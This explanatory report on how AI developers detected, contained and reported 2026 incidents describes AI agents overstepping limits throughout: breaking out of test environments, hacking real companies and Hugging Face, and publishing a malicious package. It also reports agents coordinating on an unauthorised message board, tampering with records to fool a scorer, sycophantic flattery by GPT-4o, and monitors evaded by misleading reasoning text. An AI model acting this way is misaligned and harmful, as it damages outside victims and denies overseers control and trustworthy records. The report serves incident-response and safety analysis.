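On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to check whether Claude had also reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its staff began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, found signs of internet access and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July they had identified three incidents. On 27 July they notified the affected organisations and Irregular,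 the outside company that had built the tests, and on 30 July they published an account.

The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents took place in six of them, or about 1 run in 23,500. In each, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's computer and find hidden information. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

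The most damaging incident spanned four of the six runs. The fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems. It took passwords and other credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. In the remaining incident, an unreleased Anthropic research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

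The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic could reach two of the three organisations before it published, and neither had detected the break-in. PyPI's security systems caught and removed the malicious package within about an hour. That limited the damage, but Anthropic learned of the package only when it read its own transcripts.

Nobody had read those transcripts earlier because Anthropic had largely left tests out of its monitoring. It watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample afterwards. Sampling works well for common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If six runs in 141,006 contain a break-in, a random 1% sample has about a 6% chance of including any of them. A 10% sample has a 47% chance, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the break-in.

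Anthropic admits that the two companies could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by checking every route to the internet before the tests, watching the logs live, or reading the transcripts and network records more thoroughly. Anthropic has since built a classifier that checks for attempts to leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any action it flags, ends the task and alerts a person.

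### The fourth incident and the wider search

The July search was quick but incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate. The set included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during another of Irregular's tests after it was unable to abort its task.

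Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from model training and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed these and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

The base-rate problem is more extreme here than in the invented example. The four incidents consisted of seven runs, about 1 in 69 million of the transcripts searched. A person reading 200 transcripts a day would need 46,000 days to get through the 9.2 million flags, so Anthropic probably could not have done the second stage without an AI reviewer. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that almost no other developer could search on this scale. It also points out that a company's legal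 duty to report an incident begins only when the company knows about it.

Finding the known incidents again is some evidence that the search worked. It resembles a seeded test, in which staff place a known, harmless example of a failure in the stream of activity to see whether the process catches it. But Anthropic designed the search after studying those incidents, so finding them is weaker evidence that the search would catch failures of a different kind. Anthropic's October disclosures showed that there were also less serious events to find, including the false police tip.

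### From operational failure to misalignment

To detect a failure, staff have to notice the event and recognise what kind of failure it is. Anthropic changed its diagnosis within two months. In July it considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. The harness is the software that runs a model in a test, and alignment is the match between a model's behaviour and what its developer intends. Anthropic argued that Claude had false information about its surroundings and took real systems for part of the exercise. Axios corrected its story *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to make clear that, by Anthropic's account, the models had not escaped and the connection was already open.

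By 31 August Anthropic was blaming both its operational security and the models. In September it named two faults in the models: biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing, and recklessness, meaning they tended to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs.

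Several experiments supported the new diagnosis. In one, staff took the results Mythos 5 had received from the systems it contacted and showed them to other copies of the model, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. It was evidently able to recognise a real system but rarely did so during its task.

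Staff also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, and added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but its behaviour hardly changed. It still took actions outside the test in about 45% of reruns, and it gave up its original way of publishing the package only when the added text said outright that the system was live on the public internet. If the model had acted only because it mistakenly believed the internet wasn't real, stronger evidence that it was real should have changed its behaviour more.

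The other models' transcripts also complicated the July account. Opus 4.7 had written that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. Anthropic had at first been somewhat encouraged that the research model decided to stop. When staff reran that transcript, the model usually continued, so its decision may have been luck.

These experiments can't reproduce the original conditions exactly, and AI models graded many of the results. Anthropic is also investigating itself, though its agreement with METR gives METR wide access to transcripts and staff. Anthropic stood to benefit from the July diagnosis, which was more favorable to its models, but its later evidence counted against that diagnosis.

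The new diagnosis meant that Anthropic had to look for other open connections and also for reckless behaviour, even where internet access was intended. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

Anthropic also checked whether its current monitors would have caught the three July incidents. Its new live monitors reliably caught this sort of behaviour. A separate set, which reads transcripts afterwards, caught two of the incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5. These monitors take the model's written reasoning into account, and Mythos 5 had written that the environment was simulated, so the monitor did not count the harm as real. The same misleading text had contributed to the human investigators' mistake in July. The advice to check an agent's account against logs it cannot alter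 therefore applies to automated monitors too.

### How long detection took

Irregular's tests led to break-ins by other companies' models too. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May 2026, and Meta had disclosed a similar breach, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google learned of the Gemini break-ins from Irregular in late July, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*.

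The table shows how long the developer took to detect each of four events. Anthropic's dates come from the company, and Google's come from its statements to the press. Where a company gave only a month, the range runs from the shortest to the longest possible delay.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer noticed | Delay | What brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | 26 to 35 weeks | Anthropic staff gathering transcripts for METR |
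| Earliest of the three incidents Anthropic reported in July | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 12 to 16 weeks | Anthropic's review after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Gemini's break-ins at three companies | May 2026 | Late July 2026 | 7 to 13 weeks | A notice from Irregular |
| False police tip by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 10 weeks | Anthropic's wider transcript review |

The differences between the companies mean little because there are very few cases, and a delay can be calculated only for an event that someone eventually found. Anthropic has the longest delay in the table partly because it searched so far back, and a company that never checked its January transcripts would look better.

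None of these events was discovered because a monitor raised an alarm while it was happening. The Los Angeles Times reported that the Philadelphia police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. Similarly, the two companies that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed their break-ins. Detection also spread from one company to the next, as when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular had known about the open connection before then, and Irregular says that it notified all the affected developers in late July. Google's discovery was therefore probably an indirect result of OpenAI's decision to publish.

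Published figures often mix detection with later steps. The security executive who wrote about the October practices in TechRadar compares Anthropic's delay in noticing the police tip with the "roughly four months" that Google took to confirm its May break-ins. But Google had known about the break-ins for about seven or eight weeks of that time, and confirmed them only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them, so only the rest was a delay in detection. He also writes that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach involving a government health portal. That figure comes from his article rather than from OpenAI, and it includes any time between OpenAI noticing the breach and notifying Australia.

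The whole delay between a break-in and the notice matters to the victim, regardless of which part was slow. According to the same article, companies commonly keep their security logs for 90 days, so the evidence may be gone before anyone tells them to look. When Anthropic sent its notices on 27 July, a break-in from April was between 88 and 117 days old. The January break-in was at least six months old before Anthropic knew of it, and a victim that kept its logs for 90 days would no longer have had the records to check Anthropic's account.

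## From a warning to a correction

After someone notices a failure, a company still has to take several steps to correct it, and it can fail at any of them. At the kitchen shop, the bookkeeper discovered the wrong refunds, but the losses stopped only when the manager withdrew the refund tool.

Triage means judging how serious an alert is and who needs to know about it. Someone with the authority to stop the system then has to decide whether to stop it. Containment limits the damage before staff know the cause, for instance by cutting an agent's network connection. Diagnosis finds the cause, and repair removes it. Before restarting the system, staff need proof that the repair works. They also have to notify anyone affected, often before the diagnosis is complete, because victims may need to change passwords or save their logs the same day.

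OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is an unusually well-documented case of these steps going wrong. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had several warnings in the seven weeks before its agents broke in.

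### The warnings before the breach

OpenAI was training new research models and testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a weakness in software. It ran the test without some of the safeguards it uses for customers, to measure the models' full abilities. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they shared an internal service that supplied them with software packages.

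In May, agents in training runs began using this service as an unauthorised message board, where they left each other notes. By 26 May some had also used it to reach the internet. Around that time, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team observed an agent using the board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not identify the team or explain what it did next. The team had seen two limits fail, and presumably someone could have paused the training run.

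On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert about suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

Detection had worked this time. The responders knew which run to stop two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has not published the responders' reasons for not stopping it. They may have thought that signs of hacking were normal in a hacking test, but these agents were misusing OpenAI's own systems as well as attacking their assigned targets.

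The agents continued until late on 4 July, when their heavy activity knocked out the package service. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI then rebuilt the service, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

These responders had the authority to shut down a service and did so. Whoever approved the restart could also have kept the tests off for longer. But the leaders in charge of the response did not understand why the agents' communication mattered or know about the message board, even though one team had seen it in May and responders had identified it in June.

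The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, but the repair failed about 47 hours later, when agents reached the internet through the service. On 8 July they also set up a new message board.

### The breach and the response

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used the new board and about 700 joined the attack. They broke out of their test environment on 9 July. From 11 to 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems, where they obtained limited internal data and four private collections of code.

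Nobody at OpenAI had noticed that this was happening. OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), but did not run them on these tests. A few agents wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to take part, which these monitors might have detected. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight. The alert of 27 June had also reached people, and a page would have helped only if the person who received it acted.

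Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, still unaware that its own models had carried out the intrusion, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether it had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July another security alert led OpenAI to agents that were compromising its own research infrastructure, and it began stopping ExploitGym runs, 22 days after on-call staff had let the run continue. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. If the two companies had compared evidence on 17 July, they might have made the connection three days earlier.

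Containment took longer. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July it found another version from the same family still running and shut that down too.

OpenAI notified Hugging Face on 20 July and issued its first public notice on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing resources for building cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

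### What OpenAI and METR concluded

OpenAI's two documents of 26 August differ on how far the company was at fault. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that they "should have". In the summary, OpenAI also admitted that weaknesses in how it escalated and responded to early signs of misalignment had contributed to the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

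The second wording fits the evidence better. By 27 June, responders had confirmed that agents were communicating without permission and using an internal service to reach other systems. The danger of such behaviour was also publicly known. In May, METR had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI was one of the four companies that contributed information.

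METR did not judge OpenAI staff's decisions. Its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI also set the review period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the observation in May and the attack on its own infrastructure on 19 July. Three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment, but they could not query the main model, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR disclosed that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

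There is no independent account of why the run continued after 27 June. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, finds it astonishing that staff could see agents messaging each other or using the internet and not react more strongly. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

METR found that, of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined the attack, even though agents recognised that it was outside their task. So responders can't safely treat one agent's strange behaviour as an isolated case if that agent can communicate with others.

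The agents also tried to falsify their own records, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined showed signs of successful tampering. All the tampering METR saw was small in scale and seemed meant to deceive the automated scorer rather than people, but METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler changes.

### Who has to prove what

OpenAI has since changed its rules for responders. For the most severe alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also defining who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and working on software that would end a test if nobody answers an alert.

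The default therefore changes from continuing to pausing, which makes sense when a pause costs much less than a breach. Suppose a pause costs $50,000 in idle computers and staff time, and a breach would cost $5 million. Pausing is cheaper on average if the chance that the alert is real exceeds 50,000 ÷ 5,000,000, or 1%. Responders who wait until they are fairly sure the alert is real will pause too late. But one unnecessary pause a day would cost about $18 million a year, so a company with poor monitors will be tempted to relax the rule.

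This rule might not have stopped the run on 27 June. The alert about that run came from ordinary security software, whereas OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring. Staff also need to know what counts as a false alarm. If they are allowed to dismiss real but unauthorised activity because it occurred during a hacking test, they could make the same decision again.

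### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI had to make a similar decision about a consumer product in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and could encourage anger or impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's account, published that May, some expert testers said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its standard test results looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy, so the testers' impressions were all it had to weigh against the favourable results. It released the update on 24 and 25 April, and later called this the wrong decision.

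Over the weekend it became clear that something was wrong, and late on Sunday 27 April OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later concluded that several training changes had probably combined to cause the problem. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

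In this case, the people who approved the release knew about the warning and gave it too little weight. In July 2026, the leaders who handled the outage didn't know about the message board. Giving testers' opinions more weight would help with the first problem, but the second requires a way for one team to pass concerns to another.

OpenAI could also correct the GPT-4o update quickly because customers noticed the fault and OpenAI still had the old version. It could not undo conversations that had already happened, just as it could not undo the theft of Hugging Face's data. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block launches over behavioural problems even when measurements looked good. This would not have helped much in 2026, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model that drove the breach.

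### The ten federal practices

The table applies each of the ten voluntary practices in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) to the Hugging Face case.

| Stage | Practice | Likely effect in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Could have prevented the breach by separating the agents and closing indirect routes to the internet |
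| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and staff readiness | Could have turned the May observation and the June alert into formal incidents |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Could have revealed the renewed activity from 8 July |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | Could have shown that the chain-of-thought monitors did not cover these tests |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Could have alerted leaders to the message board before the restart |
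| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Could have stopped the run on 27 June |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Could have delayed the restart on 7 July |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Could have linked the two investigations sooner, after the damage |
| Report | 9. Notify government | No effect on the breach |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | No effect on the breach, but useful to other developers |

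The practice on shutting down undesired activity is the most likely to have changed the outcome. The agencies recommend written shutdown policies for unintended activity and for failures of control, according to The Vanguard USA. Such a policy would have removed the on-call staff's discretion over the decision on 27 June. But stopping that one run would not have been enough, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July onward. OpenAI would have had to suspend all similar tests until it understood the cause.

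The restart was the next opportunity. The agencies want senior leaders to be satisfied with the level of risk before testing resumes, as National Law Review also notes. But OpenAI's leaders did not know about the board, so they could have approved the restart in good faith. The practice on evidence would have helped. On 5 July, OpenAI had preserved the package service's storage, which probably contained the agents' messages. Someone needed to read them before the tests resumed.

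Better technical controls might have made all of these decisions unnecessary. The agencies recommend limiting agents to approved network destinations and sending all their traffic through a monitored gateway. OpenAI already restricted its agents' access, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in the software that enforced the restriction. The agencies tell developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so developers need several independent barriers and a quick way to stop the agents when a barrier fails.

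The agencies published the practices three months after this case, so it isn't surprising that they fit it. The practices also leave the important thresholds to each company, so a developer could adopt a shutdown policy and still classify the activity of 27 June as minor. Responders at OpenAI most needed guidance on judging severity. The agencies tell companies to score the severity of incidents, but list severity scores among the areas that need future work.

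### What limits repair

When OpenAI rebuilt its package service, it fixed the server but did not change the models. The agents that created the new message board had trained during the weeks when the old one was available. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing their surroundings, and that this behaviour had become more common during one of the training runs. Closing one route therefore did not remove the agents' tendency to look for others.

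The test gave the agents a reason to look, because 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now plans to isolate its models more strictly and to reward them for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

The choice of repair also depends on what the agents were trying to do. In its technical report, OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to steal. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many already had the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. If METR is right, hiding the answers more securely would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

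Proving that a repair works is harder than making it. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. Even if attempts were alike and independent, three failures would only rule out a success rate above 63%, at the 95% confidence level. A tester would need about 30,000 attempts without a success to show, with the same confidence, that fewer than 1 in 10,000 succeeds. Agents also change their methods, so even 30,000 failures would be little evidence about a method that nobody had tried.

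OpenAI's later evidence has a similar weakness. In a new test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and instructions used in ChatGPT. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack. One success may be enough when agents share a message board, because the first agent to succeed can tell the others.

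Outside checks can help if they continue after the repair. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that they found several weaknesses, some of which could have let agents avoid monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October.

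Repair after misuse has a different limit, because closing an account does not change what its owner wants to do. Suppose a banned user takes one day to open a new account, and the provider takes 30 days to find and close it. The user has access for 30 days out of every 31, or 97% of the time. Halving the detection time to 15 days only reduces this to 94%. The provider may do better to make returning harder, for example by checking identities or blocking payment details used on banned accounts. Neither measure stops someone from moving to another provider, or to a model on their own computer.

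OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because the model ran on its own servers. A developer can't withdraw a model once it has published the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training, because anyone who has a copy of them can run it. The developer can take down the download page and release a safer version, but it can't delete other people's copies or make them switch. People with copies can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

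Even inside one company, finding every copy of a model is difficult. OpenAI controlled all the computers that held its research models, yet it found another version running nine days after it began containment. It expects openly available models to reach comparable hacking abilities soon. If a developer discovers a dangerous fault in one of those models after release, the remaining repairs will mostly be up to the people it could harm, who will need to fix their own software before someone uses the model against them.

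## Reporting incidents outside the company

People can protect themselves from a dangerous model only if someone tells them about the danger. A developer that quietly fixes a fault protects its own customers, but other companies may have the same fault without knowing it. In January 2026, a Claude model broke into outside systems during one of Irregular's tests, and Google's Gemini did the same in May. If Anthropic had noticed the January break-in and reported it promptly, Google might have checked its own tests before the May incident.

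A regulator that receives reports can investigate, alert victims and compare cases from several companies, which may reveal patterns that no single company could see. A duty to report may also make companies more careful. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites research which found that requiring companies in the United States to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average.

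Developers can also warn each other directly. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls this continuous exchange information sharing and distinguishes it from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated authority. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the developers that have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. It is unclear how they use the agreement in practice.

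### What companies have to report

| Rule | What companies must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay, or within 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |
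| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| White House demand of October 2026 | Security incidents involving AI models | Not clearly defined | Immediately |

Of the three laws, the EU's defines a serious incident most broadly. The definition covers incidents that lead, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The voluntary code allows companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, have a separate duty to report to national regulators. They may send an incomplete report first and add the details later, which Wei and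 Heim think may suit severe incidents.

California's definition is much narrower. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report if someone dies or is injured because the company lost control of a model, or because an outsider stole or altered its weights. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

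Legislators narrowed the law by weakening a provision on hacking so that companies have to report hacking only when it causes physical harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

New York will require companies to report much faster, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an analysis from the law firm Wiley. But the state's law uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*), so it may miss many of the same events. Companies must report the date, a short description of the event, why it qualifies, and whether it involved their internal use of a model.

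After Anthropic disclosed the false visa applications and police tip, the White House demanded that AI companies report incidents. The Super Intelligence Force announced that companies had a national security duty to do so immediately and to repair the damage. Its head, Jay Clayton, also told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and everyone affected, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*. The statement warned that the government would not tolerate delays but named no penalties. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that it is unclear how anyone would monitor compliance.

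The demand was a sharp change from a month earlier, when the administration's framework for advanced AI had no process for companies to publicly report incidents caused by unreleased models, according to sources quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October are voluntary. The agencies ask companies to share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA, and to inform the public as early as feasible where appropriate, The Vanguard USA reported. An American developer could therefore read in the same month that reporting was a duty and that it was optional. Without a federal law that defines an incident and sets a penalty, reporting is probably closer to optional legally, except where state law or existing cybersecurity rules apply.

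### The Hugging Face breach under these rules

On 10 August 2026, a California official, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Most of the definition clearly didn't apply, because nobody was hurt, nobody stole OpenAI's weights and the damage was far below $1 billion.

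The part about deception is less clear. The law excludes deception only in a test designed to provoke it, and OpenAI's test measured hacking, though KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Some agents also tried to falsify their own records. METR published its evidence of this on 26 August, more than two weeks after Snow spoke. The state could still reasonably conclude that the law did not apply, because the tampering seemed to be aimed at an automated scorer, and the law also requires a materially higher catastrophic risk. But the wording is so vague that a company can usually find a reason not to report.

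OpenAI did notify the EU. But EU rules don't require an independent investigation of an incident or make developers routinely share what they learn from it, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for the research organisation GovAI. The public has METR's account only because OpenAI invited outside investigators, on terms that excluded the company's own response.

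A shorter deadline would not have helped once OpenAI knew what had happened. It connected the breach to its own models on 20 July and announced it the next day, soon enough to meet even New York's 72-hour deadline. A report about an earlier incident might have helped more. On 27 June, OpenAI discovered that agents were misusing an internal service. If the law had covered that discovery, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, 11 days before the agents began to compromise Hugging Face's production systems. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, when the attack was already under way. A regulator would also have needed the power to pause the tests and staff who understood the report.

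### Designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, pesticides and healthcare. They identified seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make. The right-hand column applies them to California's law.

| Choice | Options | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures or holding companies accountable | Mixed, with penalties for failing to report |
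| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments and others | Developers must report and the public may, to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety, and security in a few cases |
| How far the risk developed | A hazard, a hazard exposed to the outside world, a near miss or actual harm | Mostly actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
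| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | State review and, from 2027, an anonymised yearly summary |

A reporting system's goal affects most of the other choices about its design. People are more willing to describe their mistakes to someone who can't punish them, but a regulator that wants to hold a company accountable needs names and the power to impose penalties. Few systems try both to learn from mistakes and to hold companies accountable, and Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both goals may need two separate systems.

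In American aviation, the agency that collects incident reports is separate from the regulator. Pilots and other staff can report problems to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the space agency NASA runs. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system received more than 2 million reports between 1975 and 2023. Rail companies had the chance to join a similar NASA scheme, but NASA's neutrality was evidently not enough to persuade most of them. Only 23 of about 800 joined, and some of those later left because they thought the scheme was ineffective.

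AI may be more like rail than aviation. Developers compete fiercely, guard their technical details, and have almost no labour unions, which help run some of the aviation regulator's other reporting schemes. Removing names would also hide little, because there are so few leading developers. Anyone who read an anonymised account of hundreds of agents attacking a model-sharing platform would know which company had written it.

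Information about AI failures is also spread among many people. Of Europeans who report a problem with a consumer product, 81% tell the retailer or service provider, 26% tell the manufacturer and only 10% tell a government agency, according to a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite. Likewise, a customer overcharged by the kitchen shop's agent would probably complain to the shop. If only the model's developer had a duty to report, the complaint might never reach a regulator.

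Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, want reports from the whole supply chain because a developer often can't observe what happens to a model after others download it. They also criticise New York for deciding whom to regulate by the cost and computing power of training. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang would instead look at how much autonomy a system has, which tools it uses and where people use it. That would cover more of the dangerous systems, but a regulator can count computing operations more easily than it can measure autonomy.

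### Near misses and internal tests

GovAI makes seven recommendations. Governments should:

1. require reports of near misses;
2. cover incidents during training, evaluation and a company's internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events;
4. make it easier to trace an agent to the company responsible;
5. specify which records developers must keep;
6. test legal protections for companies that report early and candidly;
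7. make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out and share the lessons with the industry.

Several of these measures would have helped in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents had attacked it, so a reliable way to trace them could have saved days. An independent investigator with legal powers could have asked why staff let the tests continue on 27 June. A record-keeping rule would help victims of incidents that take months to discover.

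The argument for reporting near misses is that they are far more common than disasters. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A regulator that hears only about the worst cases has few examples to learn from and learns of them too late to help the victims. The argument for reporting incidents in internal tests is even stronger, because developers often test their most capable models with some safeguards switched off. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and the break-ins during Irregular's tests all began in such tests or similar exercises, outside ordinary customer use.

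The main objection is that regulators would receive more reports than they could read. One healthcare estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event. TechRadar counted roughly 30 disclosures from July to October 2026, and about half involved an outside party. If each of those 15 corresponded to 300 near misses, four companies would have filed 4,500 reports in four months, or about 37 a day. Nobody knows whether the hospital ratio applies to AI. But a properly staffed office could handle even 37 reports a day, since the aviation system has averaged about 114 a day over its history.

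The definition of a near miss could cause a bigger problem than the ratio. During a hacking test, an agent may try thousands of outside addresses, and a firewall may block them all. If every blocked attempt counted as a near miss, the reports would be useless. A better threshold might be the failure of a barrier, even if a second barrier then stopped the agent. That threshold would have covered OpenAI's discovery of 27 June but not the ordinary activity of a hacking test. Wei and Heim warn against vague thresholds because companies exploit them. When some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification rules, companies did not disclose them even when thieves had also taken the key.

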